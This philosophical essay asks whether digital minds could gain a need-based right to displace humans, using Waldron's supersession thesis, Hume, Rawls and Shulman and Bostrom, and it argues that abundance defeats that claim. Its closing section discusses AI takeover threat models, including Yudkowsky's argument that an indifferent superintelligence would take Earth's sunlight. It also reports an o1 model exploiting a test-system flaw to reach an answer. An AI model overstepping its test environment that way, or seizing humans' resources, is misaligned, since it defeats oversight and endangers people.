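# Cosmic abundance and the scarcity premise: testing the need-based case for displacing humans

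## The supersession argument and why it depends on scarcity

In political philosophy, the supersession thesis is the claim that a holding that was unjust when it began can become just if circumstances change, and that changed circumstances can also limit a holding that was just when it began. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, set it out in a 1992 article, *Superseding Historic Injustice*. He had in mind the land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples in New Zealand, Australia and North America, and most writing on the thesis still concerns such land.

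The same reasoning could apply to artificial minds. Suppose that they come to exist in large numbers, that their interests matter morally, and that they cannot live without energy, land and materials that humans now hold. Someone might argue that the human title to those resources has lapsed and that the artificial minds, as humanity's successors, may take them over. *Displacement* here means removing humans from Earth, or from control of the resources they live on, or letting them die out, in favour of AI successors.

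The supersession argument depends on scarcity as much as on a moral principle. Humans need fairly little to live on, and Earth holds a tiny part of the matter and energy that a civilisation starting here might one day reach. If there is enough for everyone, a newcomer in need can use some of the rest and has no need-based claim to what humans hold. Whether the argument applies to humans therefore depends largely on why the owners in Waldron's examples lose their exclusive right, and on whether anything similar could happen to humans.

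### Three cases at a waterhole

In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) restates the argument with a model from his 1992 article. Several groups (the Es, the Fs, the Gs and so on) live on a large bounded plain. Each takes a waterhole for itself, and everyone knows that there are enough holes for all of them. While that remains true, the Gs do nothing wrong by using their hole without asking anyone, or by turning away Fs who want to drink from it, since the Fs have water of their own.

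In the drought case, an ecological disaster dries up every water hole in the east of the plain except the one that belongs to the Gs. Although nobody has wronged anybody, Waldron argues that the Gs are no longer entitled to keep the Fs out, and perhaps not entitled to use the hole as casually as before. They may have to ration the water so that it meets the needs of everyone in the east.

In the intrusion case, before the drought, the Fs greedily take a share of the Gs' water by force while barring the Gs from the Fs' hole. This is an injustice. Then the eastern holes dry up, including the Fs' own, and the Fs become entitled to the share they had been stealing. Waldron claims that their use of the Gs' hole is no longer unjust, not merely that the injustice is too awkward to undo. The Fs may still owe the Gs compensation for the earlier theft.

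In the stranded-children case, the Fs could have walked to working water in the west after the disaster if they had stayed at their own waterhole. But they moved in beside the Gs, and the walk from there is too long. Waldron grants, for the sake of argument, that the intruders themselves may have become undeserving, but their infant children have not. Many of the children would die on the trek, and they had no say in being born beside the Gs' waterhole. So the Gs must share with everyone in the vicinity, including the intruders, even though the Fs' own wrongdoing created the situation that obliges the Gs to share. The duty lasts at least until the Fs can feasibly move elsewhere.

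All three cases depend on people having to use this water because they can't get to any other. The Fs appear first as innocent neighbours, then as thieves, then as the children of thieves, and the answer is the same each time. Without the drought, the answer would reverse. Waldron describes the condition as people having "no practicable choice" but to stay and live off the resource at hand, and "practicable" is less demanding than "possible". In the stranded-children case there is still water on the plain, and a few of the Fs might survive the walk to it, but the children's claim stands. Scarcity of the relevant kind therefore depends on what particular claimants can get to, and a full waterhole beyond walking range does not relieve it. Likewise, the riches of space count against AI successors' claim on Earth only to the extent that the successors could actually reach them.

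Waldron stresses that the passage of time does not by itself supersede an injustice, partly because critics tend to read his thesis as a promise that any theft becomes respectable if the thief holds on long enough. The drought takes effect within a year. In New Zealand the change took generations because populations grow slowly. He adds that the passing years may just as well deepen an injustice as dissolve it. He knows of no argument that rests on duration alone, although he allows that the legal doctrine of adverse possession, under which long occupation can give the occupier title, comes close. On this view, AI systems that had run on Earth for a century would not gain a claim to it from the length of their stay.

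How the cases end is just as important. The Gs lose their exclusive right and a good deal of comfort, but they go on drinking, and no version of the model sends them into the desert. Waldron borrows a phrase from Kant to express the spirit of the thesis, that people whom events have thrown "unavoidably side by side" must divide what is around them fairly, as a newly formed community would.

### How a blameless owner loses a right

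The drought case matters most for humans and AI, since humans did not steal Earth from machines. Waldron does not use the word "supersession" for this case because it contains no injustice to supersede. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the strong sense, the duties that flow from a past wrong lose their moral weight because circumstances have changed. In the weak sense, which covers the drought, someone loses a right because circumstances have changed, whether or not anyone did wrong.

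A right is superseded in the weak sense when its holder loses it involuntarily and through no wrongdoing, a newer right takes its place, and a change of circumstances explains both the loss and the replacement. At the waterhole, the Gs lose their right to exclude and the Fs gain a right to drink, both because the other holes failed.

Truccone-Borgogno uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of rights to explain how a right could vanish through no fault of its holder. For Raz, a person has a right when some interest of theirs is weighty enough to put other people under a duty, and nothing on the other side outweighs it. While the Fs have their own water, the duty to stay away from the Gs' water hole burdens them very little. Once they have none, keeping that duty would kill them, and the Gs' interest in undisturbed drinking cannot justify so heavy a duty. The right disappears because the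 burden on the Fs has grown, even if the Gs' interest is the same as before.

The same article illustrates this with a numerical example. Two groups, North and South, must share a carbon budget of 300 units across three generations. A fair division gives each generation of each group 50 units, and 25 are enough to cover its basic needs. The North's first generation burns 100. The South's first generation and both groups' second generations use 50 each, which leaves only 50 for the two groups' last generations to share. The South's last generation had a right to 50, but claiming all of it would leave the North's last generation with nothing. That right therefore no longer holds, and each group can have 25. The South gives up only as much as the North requires for its basic needs, and still has enough to meet its own.

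Truccone-Borgogno also raises the objection that the North may not need the carbon. The article cites research that found it technically possible for 139 countries to meet 80% of their energy demand without fossil fuels by 2030, and all of it by 2050. If the North could run on solar and wind power, the South could use its whole share without pushing anyone below the level of basic needs, and would keep its right to that share. Truccone-Borgogno says a full reply would require a detailed account of what basic needs are and how people can satisfy them. The objection applies just as strongly to AI successors, and to any resource that has a substitute. If the claimant can meet the same need some other way, the owner keeps the right to the resource.

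Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, sets a version of the waterholes case on another planet. Three groups of explorers crash-land on a small world with a single landmass and three bundles of resources, each enough for one group to flourish. Much later, a natural disaster wipes out group B's bundle. Group C's is too far away for B to reach alive, but group A's is close. Harrison concludes that B may take part of A's bundle without asking, and that A would act unjustly by trying to stop B.

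Both groups fall to bare subsistence, so blameless holders like A can evidently lose a great deal under the thesis. It therefore gives little help to anyone who defends human holdings by arguing that humans acquired them honestly. But Harrison builds a limit into the case. A's bundle is large enough to keep both groups alive, and B may help itself partly because doing so does not threaten A's survival. Harrison's own concern is with redress for past wrongs, where he argues that scarcity may defeat a claim to restitution (getting the thing itself back) while leaving a claim to reparation from the wrongdoer largely untouched.

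### New Zealand, the occupied territories and Australia

Real cases are harder to judge than the waterhole example, in which the storyteller decides how much water there is. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, Maori chiefs ceded sovereignty to the British Crown in return for protection of their property, their authority and their way of life. The Crown then acquired 34 million acres, most of the South Island, from the Ngai Tahu tribe for a little over £14,750, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. A tribunal that New Zealand set up in 1975 found that the British had acted unconscionably. Waldron, whose own ancestors were settlers there, does not dispute the wrong, but he denies that justice now requires the land and the authority over it to revert to the heirs of those who lost them, as though nothing had happened since.

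Waldron's evidence is mostly demographic. New Zealand's population is about twenty times what it was in 1840. In the nineteenth century one might reasonably have told the colonists to go home, and some colonies elsewhere did fail and send their people back. That is no longer reasonable, because millions of New Zealanders of non-Maori descent have no country they could move to together. Britain is almost as far away as a place on Earth can be, and its government has made clear they would not be welcome. Waldron allows that apologies, and at least symbolic compensation, may still be due.

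The case is strong on the absence of anywhere else to go, but weaker than it looks on scarcity. A twentyfold rise in population suggests that land is short, but Waldron also lists new crops and animals, hill country that became farmable, roads, cities and modern industry, all of which let the same ground support far more people. The population figure alone therefore does not show whether returning a particular sheep run would leave any family hungry. Reibold (2019), in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, accordingly argues that current holders should keep the rights they need and the rest should go back to the original owners.

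Most of Waldron's article is about a case in which the condition is not met. He takes it as undeniable that Israel's settlements in the territories it occupied in 1967 were unjust when they began, but he does not rule out that later events might make them just. However, the settlers lack the basis for the New Zealanders' claim, because all the settlements lie within a day's walk of a state that would take their inhabitants back. He thinks many of the settlers are trying to widen their options, whereas the thesis is meant for people whose options have collapsed. Either need or ambition can lead people to occupy land, but only need supports the argument. Successors who wanted Earth because it was convenient, or because they had plans for it, would be in the settlers' position.

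Patton (2005), in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron has shown only that a distribution that began in injustice could become just in certain limited circumstances. Patton finds it unclear whether colonised Australia meets the criteria, and he argues that the consequences for Indigenous peoples' rights are smaller than people commonly think. This leaves Waldron's thesis intact but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a right has lapsed. If the conditions are in doubt even for Australia, one of the countries Waldron had in view from the start, they cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere, and the claimant has to demonstrate the change that ended the right.

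Waldron had already written in 1992 that supersession is possible but not inevitable, and that it depends on which changes matter morally and on how things have in fact changed. Christie, an Indigenous legal scholar in British Columbia, quotes the passage in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*. He argues that writers on supersession decide which changes matter from within a single tradition, and leave out Indigenous understandings of property, of how a people's tie to land can change, and of which changes are relevant. Humans and machines might have even less common ground. This is a reason to examine the version of the AI argument that rests on basic need, because few moral considerations are less controversial than the claim of a creature that will die without a resource.

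### The argument for AI successors

The argument assumes that digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, have interests that matter morally. Whether any machine will ever fit that description is a separate dispute. Without the assumption there would be nobody to make the claim, so it is fair to grant it. Digital minds would not need a waterhole, but they would need hardware, electricity and a way to shed heat, all of which require matter and energy.

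The argument below is a reconstruction, made as strong as Waldron's waterhole cases allow. Waldron wrote about human groups and does not propose this argument.

1. Humans hold Earth and its resources justly.
2. Digital minds come into existence, with basic needs that they cannot practicably meet except from what humans hold.
3. The resources within reach cannot meet the basic needs of everyone present, human and digital.
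4. Those who hold a scarce resource have no right to withhold it from others who cannot meet their basic needs without it.
5. So humans lose the right to keep Earth's resources from digital minds.
6. So digital minds may displace humans.

Premise 1 concedes to humans as much as anyone could ask, and the argument relies on the drought case to overcome it. Premise 2 gets its force from the case of the stranded children. Like the infants, a digital mind would not have chosen where or when it was created, and the recklessness of the company that made it would not count against it. The objection that humans brought the loss on themselves by making these minds does little to weaken the argument, though it might seem to breach Truccone-Borgogno's condition that the holder loses the right through no wrongdoing of their own. Most humans would have had no part in making them, and for the few who did,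 having made a needy creature is usually a reason to owe it more.

Premise 4 is the waterhole principle. Some philosophers reject it, partly because it seems to reward those who seize things and wait, and Waldron himself says he is "far from adamant" that his analysis is right. But it is hard to conclude that the Gs may let their neighbours die of thirst in the drought.

Waldron lists changes other than scarcity that could trigger supersession, but they are not much use to an advocate for a successor that has yet to take anything. One is that people grow attached to the land they live on, while those they drove out gradually build lives elsewhere. This attachment can support a claim to stay but gives nobody a reason to move in, so if anything it favours humans. Waldron also draws on David Hume's view that property begins as a truce ratifying whatever each side has managed to hold by force.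 As Waldron points out, this view gives a settler no right to prevail and leaves the other side just as free to fight back. To show in advance that humans ought to give way, the advocate has to appeal to need, and a need gives one party a claim on another's holdings only when there is too little elsewhere.

The weak points are the step from 5 to 6 and premise 3.

At the waterhole, the Gs lose only their right to exclude others. They still need the water, and their thirst counts for as much as it did before. Applied to Earth, premise 4 therefore gives humans and digital minds a joint claim, and humans would have to accept rationing, perhaps severe. To justify displacement, the advocate must claim that Earth could not support both populations even on short rations, which is why premise 3 concerns everyone's combined needs. The waterhole cases don't cover that situation, because Waldron's surviving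 hole can supply the whole of the east and Harrison's bundle can keep both groups alive. If there really were too little for both, humans would need the resource as badly as the digital minds did, and need could not explain why the newcomers should live instead. The advocate would have to add a further principle, for instance that digital minds matter more or get more good out of each unit of energy, and the argument would no longer be based on need.

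Waldron accepts that if a campaign of expulsion succeeds, and its victims have no real prospect of returning, justice must eventually respond to the population that is actually there. On this view, a displacement of humans that was wrong when it happened might lead to a world that later judges could not call unjust. But he insists that this gives nobody a reason to begin one. The prospect of later supersession does not weaken the duty to refrain from an unjust act or the duty to stop others from committing one.

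Premise 3 is a claim about quantities, and without some kind of shortage the argument falls well short of justifying displacement. Even the modest conclusion in 5, that humans must share, requires that digital minds can't reach enough resources beyond those humans hold. If they can, the situation is like that on the plain before the rains failed, and humans may tell the newcomers what the Gs could then tell the Fs, "Go off and use that and leave ours alone."

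To settle the matter, we need to know how much humans need, how much digital minds need, how much matter and energy there is, and how soon anyone could get at it. The waterhole stories stipulate these figures. We also need to define "too little" carefully, because sharing a resource can require large sacrifices, or the resource can be worth fighting over, even when there is plenty to keep everyone alive.

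## Deciding what counts as scarcity

"Scarcity" can mean at least three things, and the argument for AI successors looks stronger than it is when its advocate switches between them. *Need scarcity* means that the resources within reach cannot meet everyone's basic needs, as on a lifeboat with ten people and water for six. *Opportunity cost* is what someone gives up by not putting a resource to its next best use. A farmer who sows a field with wheat cannot graze sheep on it, whether the farmer is rich or starving. A *positional good* is something whose value depends on how its holder compares with rivals, such as first place in a league or the strongest army, so growth cannot give everyone enough of it.

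### One supply and two groups

In a hypothetical world that yields 100 units of energy a year, two humans and eight digital minds each need one unit to live decently. The humans hold 10 units and the digital minds hold 90. Together they need 10 units, a tenth of the supply, so the world does not have need scarcity.

The humans' share still has an opportunity cost. Suppose the digital minds have a use for every unit, such as larger calculations, richer virtual worlds or monuments. Each unit the humans keep is then unavailable for those plans. This would remain true if the supply rose to 1,000 units and the plans grew with it. The opportunity cost would disappear only if the digital minds ran out of things they wanted to do.

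The groups may also be rivals, each wanting the larger share for prestige or because the group with more energy could overpower the other. If the supply grows from 100 units to 1,000, a split of 51 to 49 can become 510 to 490, but the loser is no happier. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make the same point about the pleasure people take in relative status or in power over others, which they call "structurally scarce". Rivalry can also use up a surplus, so that families may go hungry in a country with plenty of grain. Hume, in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 enquiry into morals, complained that gratifying one person's vanity "frequently costs more than bread to many families".

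Now suppose the digital minds' 90 units fail, and the only energy left within their reach is the humans' 10. This case parallels the drought on Waldron's plain. The 10 units are enough for everybody if the humans live on 2 and let the digital minds have 8. If the humans' supply also shrank, to 6 units say, there would be need scarcity in the full sense, and some of the ten humans and digital minds would have to go without however they divided the energy.

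The waterhole cases therefore require a shortage measured in needs. Opportunity cost is not enough, because the Fs would have forgone extra water by leaving the Gs alone even before the drought, when Waldron counts their greedy incursion as unjust. Supersession also depends on a change of circumstances, and this opportunity cost existed from the start. If it were enough to extinguish a right to exclude, the Gs would never have had one. Rivalry is not enough either, since the Gs could turn away a group that wanted their hole in order to own the most holes on the plain.

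Nobody can draw a sharp line between needs and wants, but this matters only when supply is close to needs. In the 100-unit world, someone could underestimate needs ninefold and still correctly conclude that there was enough for everyone.

### Hume and Rawls on when justice applies

Philosophers have long connected justice with scarcity. John Rawls called the conditions under which questions of justice arise the "circumstances of justice", and he took much of the idea from Hume.

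Hume argues by imagining extreme cases. In one, nature supplies each person with whatever "his most voracious appetites can want", without work or uncertainty. Nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, because anyone who lost a thing could easily pick up another just as good. Hume finds traces of this in ordinary life. People leave air in common, and where land is plentiful but water is hard to find, they make property of the water and not the land, which is roughly how Waldron's groups behave.

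At the other extreme, a society is so short of necessities that no amount of thrift can keep most of its members alive. Hume thinks the strict rules of justice then give way to self-preservation. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owned it. He asks whether anyone would call it criminal to divide bread equally in a famine, even by force, and adds that the authorities open granaries without the owners' consent in much milder emergencies. His examples support the drought case, and in the famine the remedy is also to share, with the bread's owner getting a portion like everyone else.

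Hume pairs these extremes of supply with two of character, perfect generosity and perfect rapacity. He concludes that rules of property are useful only between the extremes, where people are partial to themselves and have to work for what they get. Rawls similarly pairs subjective circumstances, people's conflicting goals and values, with an objective one, moderate scarcity. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes moderate scarcity as a supply too small for each individual to have as much as he wants.

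Rawls thus measures moderate scarcity against wants. The 100-unit world meets his condition once its inhabitants want more than 100 units in total, even though they need only 10. Need scarcity is closer to the severe case that Hubin (1989) discusses in *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice*, where even the wisest use of goods could not give everyone an acceptable minimum. Hubin notes that Hume and Rawls both confined their principles to milder conditions.

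Questions of justice can therefore arise without anyone having a need-based claim. Opportunity cost is enough to make rules of ownership worth having, but a need-based claim to override an owner requires much more. Waldron borrows Rawls's phrase "the circumstances of justice" but says he uses it loosely, to cover technology, attitudes and the kinds of claims people make as well as scarcity. So someone who reads only that these circumstances "have changed" could mistake a change in wants or technology for a drought.

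### Whether abundance weakens human property too

Hume's argument creates a problem for anyone who defends humans by saying that AI successors don't need Earth because space has so many resources. If extreme abundance makes property pointless, human title to Earth might be pointless too, and a successor that took the planet would wrong nobody.

The inference confuses a supply many times larger than everyone's needs with abundance in Hume's sense, which satisfies every want without effort and is close at hand. Such a supply can still fall short of what ambitious minds would like to do, and the matter and energy of space are far away. Abundance on Hume's scale was once a serious political hope. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher from the Marxist tradition, says in the lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness* that losing confidence in it helped turn people of Marxist background towards moral philosophy.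 Even a civilisation spread across many stars might not restore that confidence, because wants can grow as fast as supply.

Hume's reason for dispensing with property also doesn't fit Earth. He says that taking something injures nobody if the loser can replace it at once. People can replace a breath of air that way, and perhaps a unit of starlight in a galaxy nobody has visited, but they can't replace the place where they live or the only biosphere they have. If anything, Hume's reasoning weakens a human claim to fence off distant stars, which humans don't need either.

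Estlund (2016), *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, gives a more general answer by separating three things that readers of Hume tend to confuse: the conditions in which people need rules for settling conflicts, the conditions in which such rules emerge, and the conditions in which the standard of justice applies. Estlund imagines people who keep to fair terms entirely from their own motives. They need no rules backed by sanctions, but we can still ask whether their arrangements are just. Likewise, people in a rich enough world might not bother with property law, but driving some of them from their homes could still be unjust. Estlund grants that the standard doesn't apply where nothing puts people's interests or opinions at odds, but a proposal to displace humans itself creates such a conflict.

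Another passage in Hume is more threatening to humans than the one about abundance. He imagines a species living among us that is rational but so weak, in body and mind, that it could never make us feel its resentment. He thinks we would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". If AI systems became as superior to humans as we are to those creatures, then by Hume's reasoning they would owe us no justice, and we could keep our possessions only with their permission.

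This does not support the argument from need, however, because the passage is about strength and its conclusion is the same in scarcity and in abundance. As long as humans are the stronger party, digital minds have no claim in justice under it, however desperate their need. Hume saw how easily people misuse the idea. He remarked that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in this position toward Native Americans and had abandoned justice and even humanity. Estlund's distinction also applies here, because mutual advantage may limit which rules the strong and the weak will actually adopt, but it does not follow that it limits what is just between them.

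### What different theories make of plenty

Whether abundance ends a newcomer's claim depends on the theory of justice. On a *sufficiency view*, justice requires that everyone have enough, and inequality above that line does not matter. Each digital mind in the 100-unit world has a claim to one unit and no more, even if the humans have five each. Abundance therefore ends the claim as long as each digital mind gets its unit. If a few digital minds hoarded the 90 units and let the others starve, the starving ones would be in need although nothing was scarce. Their complaint would be mainly against the hoarders, who have the most to spare. It could also extend to the humans' surplus of 8 units, but not to the 2 units the humans need to live.

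The sufficiency view is less reassuring if the threshold for having enough can rise. Some people think having enough means having enough to live as an equal among one's neighbours. The threshold then rises with the neighbours' wealth, which makes "enough" something like a positional good. The waterhole cases don't support such a generous reading, because the Fs in them are dying of thirst.

According to *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht, 2025), the political philosopher Julio Montero also sets a threshold. He holds that the supersession thesis applies only when people lack the minimum requirements of justice, which include having their basic needs met. Where everyone in the territory has that minimum, he thinks the state should respect the rights that indigenous peoples held before colonisation.

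Montero also limits what newcomers gain while they are below the threshold. Their need may entitle them to use another group's waterhole, but not to own it. They may owe compensation and may have to leave when they can meet their needs elsewhere. On this view, abundance prevents the claim from arising, and abundance that comes later ends the newcomers' right to stay. AI successors who had taken over part of Earth during a shortage would have to return it once they could live off the rest of the Solar System.

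Waldron partly disagrees. He resists the suggestion that newcomers' rights must always count for less, and he has also said that supersession is a matter of degree and that his waterholes example is at one end of a spectrum. Near the other end is an *equal-shares view*, on which everyone has a claim to the same amount of the world's resources whether they need it or not. Abundance does not end such a claim, because an unequal division of a vast supply is still unequal.

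The effect of equal shares on humans depends on the number of claimants. With ten individuals and 100 units, each is due 10. The two humans are due 20 in total but hold only 10, so the digital minds owe them energy. With 38 digital minds, an equal share falls to 2.5 units, and the humans must give up half of what they hold, though they would still have two and a half times what they need. Equality can therefore shrink human holdings even without need scarcity, but it leaves humans enough to live on as long as supply comfortably exceeds needs. The danger to humans is that digital minds could raise the number of claimants by copying themselves.

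The argument from equal shares against humans faces two difficulties. In 1992 Waldron limited his thesis to cases where people are honestly trying to arrange things justly for the future. A successor that demanded an equal division of Earth, but not of the energy it had already gathered in space, would not meet this condition. Hume thought equality of possessions could not last, because differences in skill and industry would soon upset it. Preventing that, he thought, would require an inquisition into everyone's affairs, run by an authority that could easily become a tyranny.

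*Total utilitarianism* ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. It sets no amount of resources beyond which someone's claim to more ends, so no supply is ever enough. Every unit of energy should go wherever it adds the most well-being. If digital minds turn energy into well-being more efficiently than humans do, they should have all of it, including the humans' last two units. In principle, the digital minds could have so much energy that an extra unit would add more well-being if it went to humans, but that stops being true if someone can use the unit to run an additional digital mind.

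Total utilitarianism does imply displacement, on grounds of opportunity cost alone. A utilitarian could have made the same case against the owners on Waldron's plain before the drought, when their neighbours' waterholes were full. Under the theory, those owners never had a right to exclude others, except as a useful convention, so there was no right for a change of circumstances to supersede. The case for replacing humans then depends entirely on whether total utilitarianism is correct.

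### Super-beneficiaries

The utilitarian case matters because digital minds might be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick, a critic of utilitarianism, imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism would require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom find the name insulting and use the term *super-beneficiary* instead, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish it from a *super-patient*, whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status. That possibility is more controversial, and most of their argument doesn't depend on it.

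Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. It might be cheap to run, or think thousands of times faster than a human and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might lack the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. It might also feel more intense pleasure than any human can. They support this last possibility with an evolutionary argument. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a fire within moments, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Someone designing a digital mind would not have to copy that imbalance.

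Other routes depend on what well-being is. If it is getting what one wants, an engineer could build a mind whose only desire, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. If it consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind might have more of these than any human could. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on many popular theories of well-being, a technologically mature civilisation could produce vastly more of it per unit of resources in digital minds than in humans.

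Need and capacity to benefit often occur together, but they are different. A person's need for something depends on what happens to them without it, while their capacity to benefit depends on how much they would gain from more of it. Suppose a new group on the plain has a full waterhole of its own but enjoys the Gs' water ten times as much as the Gs do. The Gs may choose to share out of generosity, but few people would think they had lost the right to refuse. If the new group's waterhole dried up, its members would have the same claim as people who enjoyed the water less.

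Several of the nine routes make the need smaller. The mind that wants fourteen stars to exist, for example, needs nothing further from anyone. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. Each mind would then need less than a hundredth of what a human needs, so a modest supply would satisfy a great many. Shulman and Bostrom say such figures would support a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds "in a situation of scarcity", but without scarcity nobody has to choose between them and humans.

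Some cases are harder to sort. Companies might delete digital minds after a short time and replace them with newer versions. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that dies young, when it could have lived for centuries, might have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. Survival is clearly a need, and abundant energy would meet it unless the number of minds grew without limit. An engineer might also build a mind that suffers terribly unless it gets 95 units a year. Its need would be real and would cause a real shortage in the 100-unit world, but the shortage would come from the decision to build the mind, much as it would if someone made copies until the supply ran out.

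Defenders of the super-beneficiary have a fair point about surplus. If a government had a spare unit of resources to give away, and one recipient would gain a hundred times more from it than another, even most non-utilitarians would count that as a reason to give it to the one who would gain more. Shulman and Bostrom rely on this when they say that the utility monster challenges most reasonable views to some degree. But the same reason is much weaker as a reason to take what someone else is living on. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, forbid redistributing other people's possessions in this way.

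They also warn against invoking a special human privilege too quickly. People have used similar claims to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and a digital mind that closely resembles a human one could fairly object to such claims. The distinction between need and capacity doesn't depend on that privilege, because it applies equally to human and digital super-beneficiaries. For example, a human with a rare gift for happiness has no better claim to a neighbour's house than anyone else does.

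### Hong's case against replacement

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to resist replacement without appealing to rights. He supposes that the resources for one happy human life could instead sustain ten "supers", each with a hundred times as much well-being. *Beneficent Replacement* is his name for the claim that such a swap always makes the world better. If that claim is true, replacing humans one after another improves the world at each step until no humans are left.

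Most standard theories of what makes one population better than another support the claim, because the swap raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, also supports it, since ten blissful newcomers still add more value than the loss of one happy human removes. Hong finds that strong "person-affecting" views, on which a world can be better only if it is better for some particular person, block the claim. But they do so by making populations with different members impossible to compare, so they don't imply that replacement would be worse.

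Hong's alternative applies the prioritarian idea to groups. It passes the total well-being of the supers and the total well-being of humans separately through a function that rises more and more slowly, then adds the results. Once the supers are doing very well, keeping some humans counts for more than extra well-being among the supers.

Suppose humans get x per cent of resources and supers get y per cent, with x + y = 100, and supers are 1,000 times as efficient. If the slowly rising function is a square root, the best split maximizes √(1000y) + √x. At that split, moving a small amount of resources either way gains nothing, which happens when y = 1000x, so humans get about 0.1 per cent. If the function is a logarithm, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice and the best split is half and half. If supers are 10,000 times as efficient, the square-root version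 gives humans about 0.01 per cent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom suggested in a compromise proposal.

Hong's argument fits awkwardly with the question of need. The square-root formula contains no minimum, and in the 100-unit world it would leave the two humans a tenth of a unit between them when they need two units. Their 0.1 per cent would be enough to live on only if the supply were above 2,000 units. So the theory opposes replacement as such, but with that function it protects actual people only in a world that is very rich compared with their needs. Abundance makes what is left for humans enough to live on, but the supers still have their claim.

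The theory also depends on how one divides individuals into groups. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if everyone counts as a separate group, and total utilitarianism or something like it if everyone belongs to a single group, in which case it again favors replacement. Hong replies that groups matter when they help to explain large differences in well-being, as being human or a super would, but he leaves a full theory of groups to others. He also admits that the theory can have the ugly result of ranking the addition of one mediocre life to a tiny royal caste above doubling the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, because that population's size already makes its total well-being high.

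Hong assumes that sacrificing humanity to a utility monster is wrong and then looks for a theory that fits, so the paper offers little to persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. It does establish that a person can consistently reject replacement while caring only about well-being and its distribution. Anyone who argues that humans should be replaced because digital minds would benefit more therefore has to defend a particular way of adding up well-being.

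### Predicting displacement and justifying it

So far the question has been whether AI successors would have a right to what humans hold. Abundance bears differently on whether they would take it. Some proponents of effective accelerationism (e/acc) argue that superintelligent AI will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers that the Solar System's size gives no such assurance.

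Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a shell or swarm of collectors to capture its light. Leaving a gap so that Earth still received sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of that light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77.18. Yudkowsky remarks that Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he is rich, and that an AI with no interest in human survival likewise will not give up even a tiny part of its light to keep humans alive.

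People who think humans could pay for their sunlight often cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law assumes both parties go on existing. It does not imply that humans could make more from the sunlight than a superintelligence could make from it directly. After cars arrived, it wasn't always profitable to buy horses enough hay to live on, and owners sent some of them to the glue factory.

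He also explains why some AI would want the last sliver of sunlight. If a company built an AI that wandered off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. His example of the tenacity that developers reward is OpenAI's o1 model. In a 2024 security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, and the model exploited a flaw in the testing system to start the program and read the answer. Wanting all of the Sun's light goes far beyond such behaviour, and Yudkowsky offers further arguments for the connection that he calls deeper and more technical.

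In a follow-up, Yudkowsky stresses how narrow the point is. Arnault could certainly spend $77 on something "if he wanted to", and whether he would depends almost entirely on that condition. Yudkowsky adds that if engineers could make an AI care about humans, the Solar System wouldn't even have to be large.

Yudkowsky's prediction rests on opportunity cost, and it could be entirely right even if the argument from need fails. In the 100-unit world, an indifferent AI with 90 units takes the humans' 10 because it has a use for them, but that use gives it no right to them. The Fs' greed likewise explains why they seized the Gs' water without justifying the seizure. The size of the supply hardly affects the prediction, since an indifferent agent will not give up even a trivial gain to spare humans. It is decisive for the justification, however, because a claimant with 90 spare units cannot plead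 need. Yudkowsky argues against inferring that successors will leave Earth alone from the fact that they can live without it. An advocate of displacement would make the reverse mistake by inferring a right to Earth from the fact that successors would profit by taking it.

The comparison with Arnault is also too kind to the AI. Arnault would be keeping his own money, whereas humans, as one commenter under the essay observed, would be asking to keep sunlight that Earth already receives. A closer analogy is a billionaire who takes the last $77 from someone who lives on it. This distinction wouldn't change an indifferent agent's calculations, but it should greatly affect how we judge the agent.

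The main reply to the prediction is that a superintelligence might care about humans slightly, and that this could be enough because sparing them would take so few resources. People similarly spend a little on preserving endangered species that are no use to them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this case in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares. According to one comment there, an advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to be almost certain that humans would cause no serious trouble. Other readers pointed out that Arnault himself has given around $100 million to charity.

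The size of the supply matters a great deal for this reply, because a given act of kindness takes a smaller share of a richer AI's wealth. The reply therefore restores some of the comfort that Yudkowsky denied to the accelerationists, but only by adding the premise about caring that they had left out.

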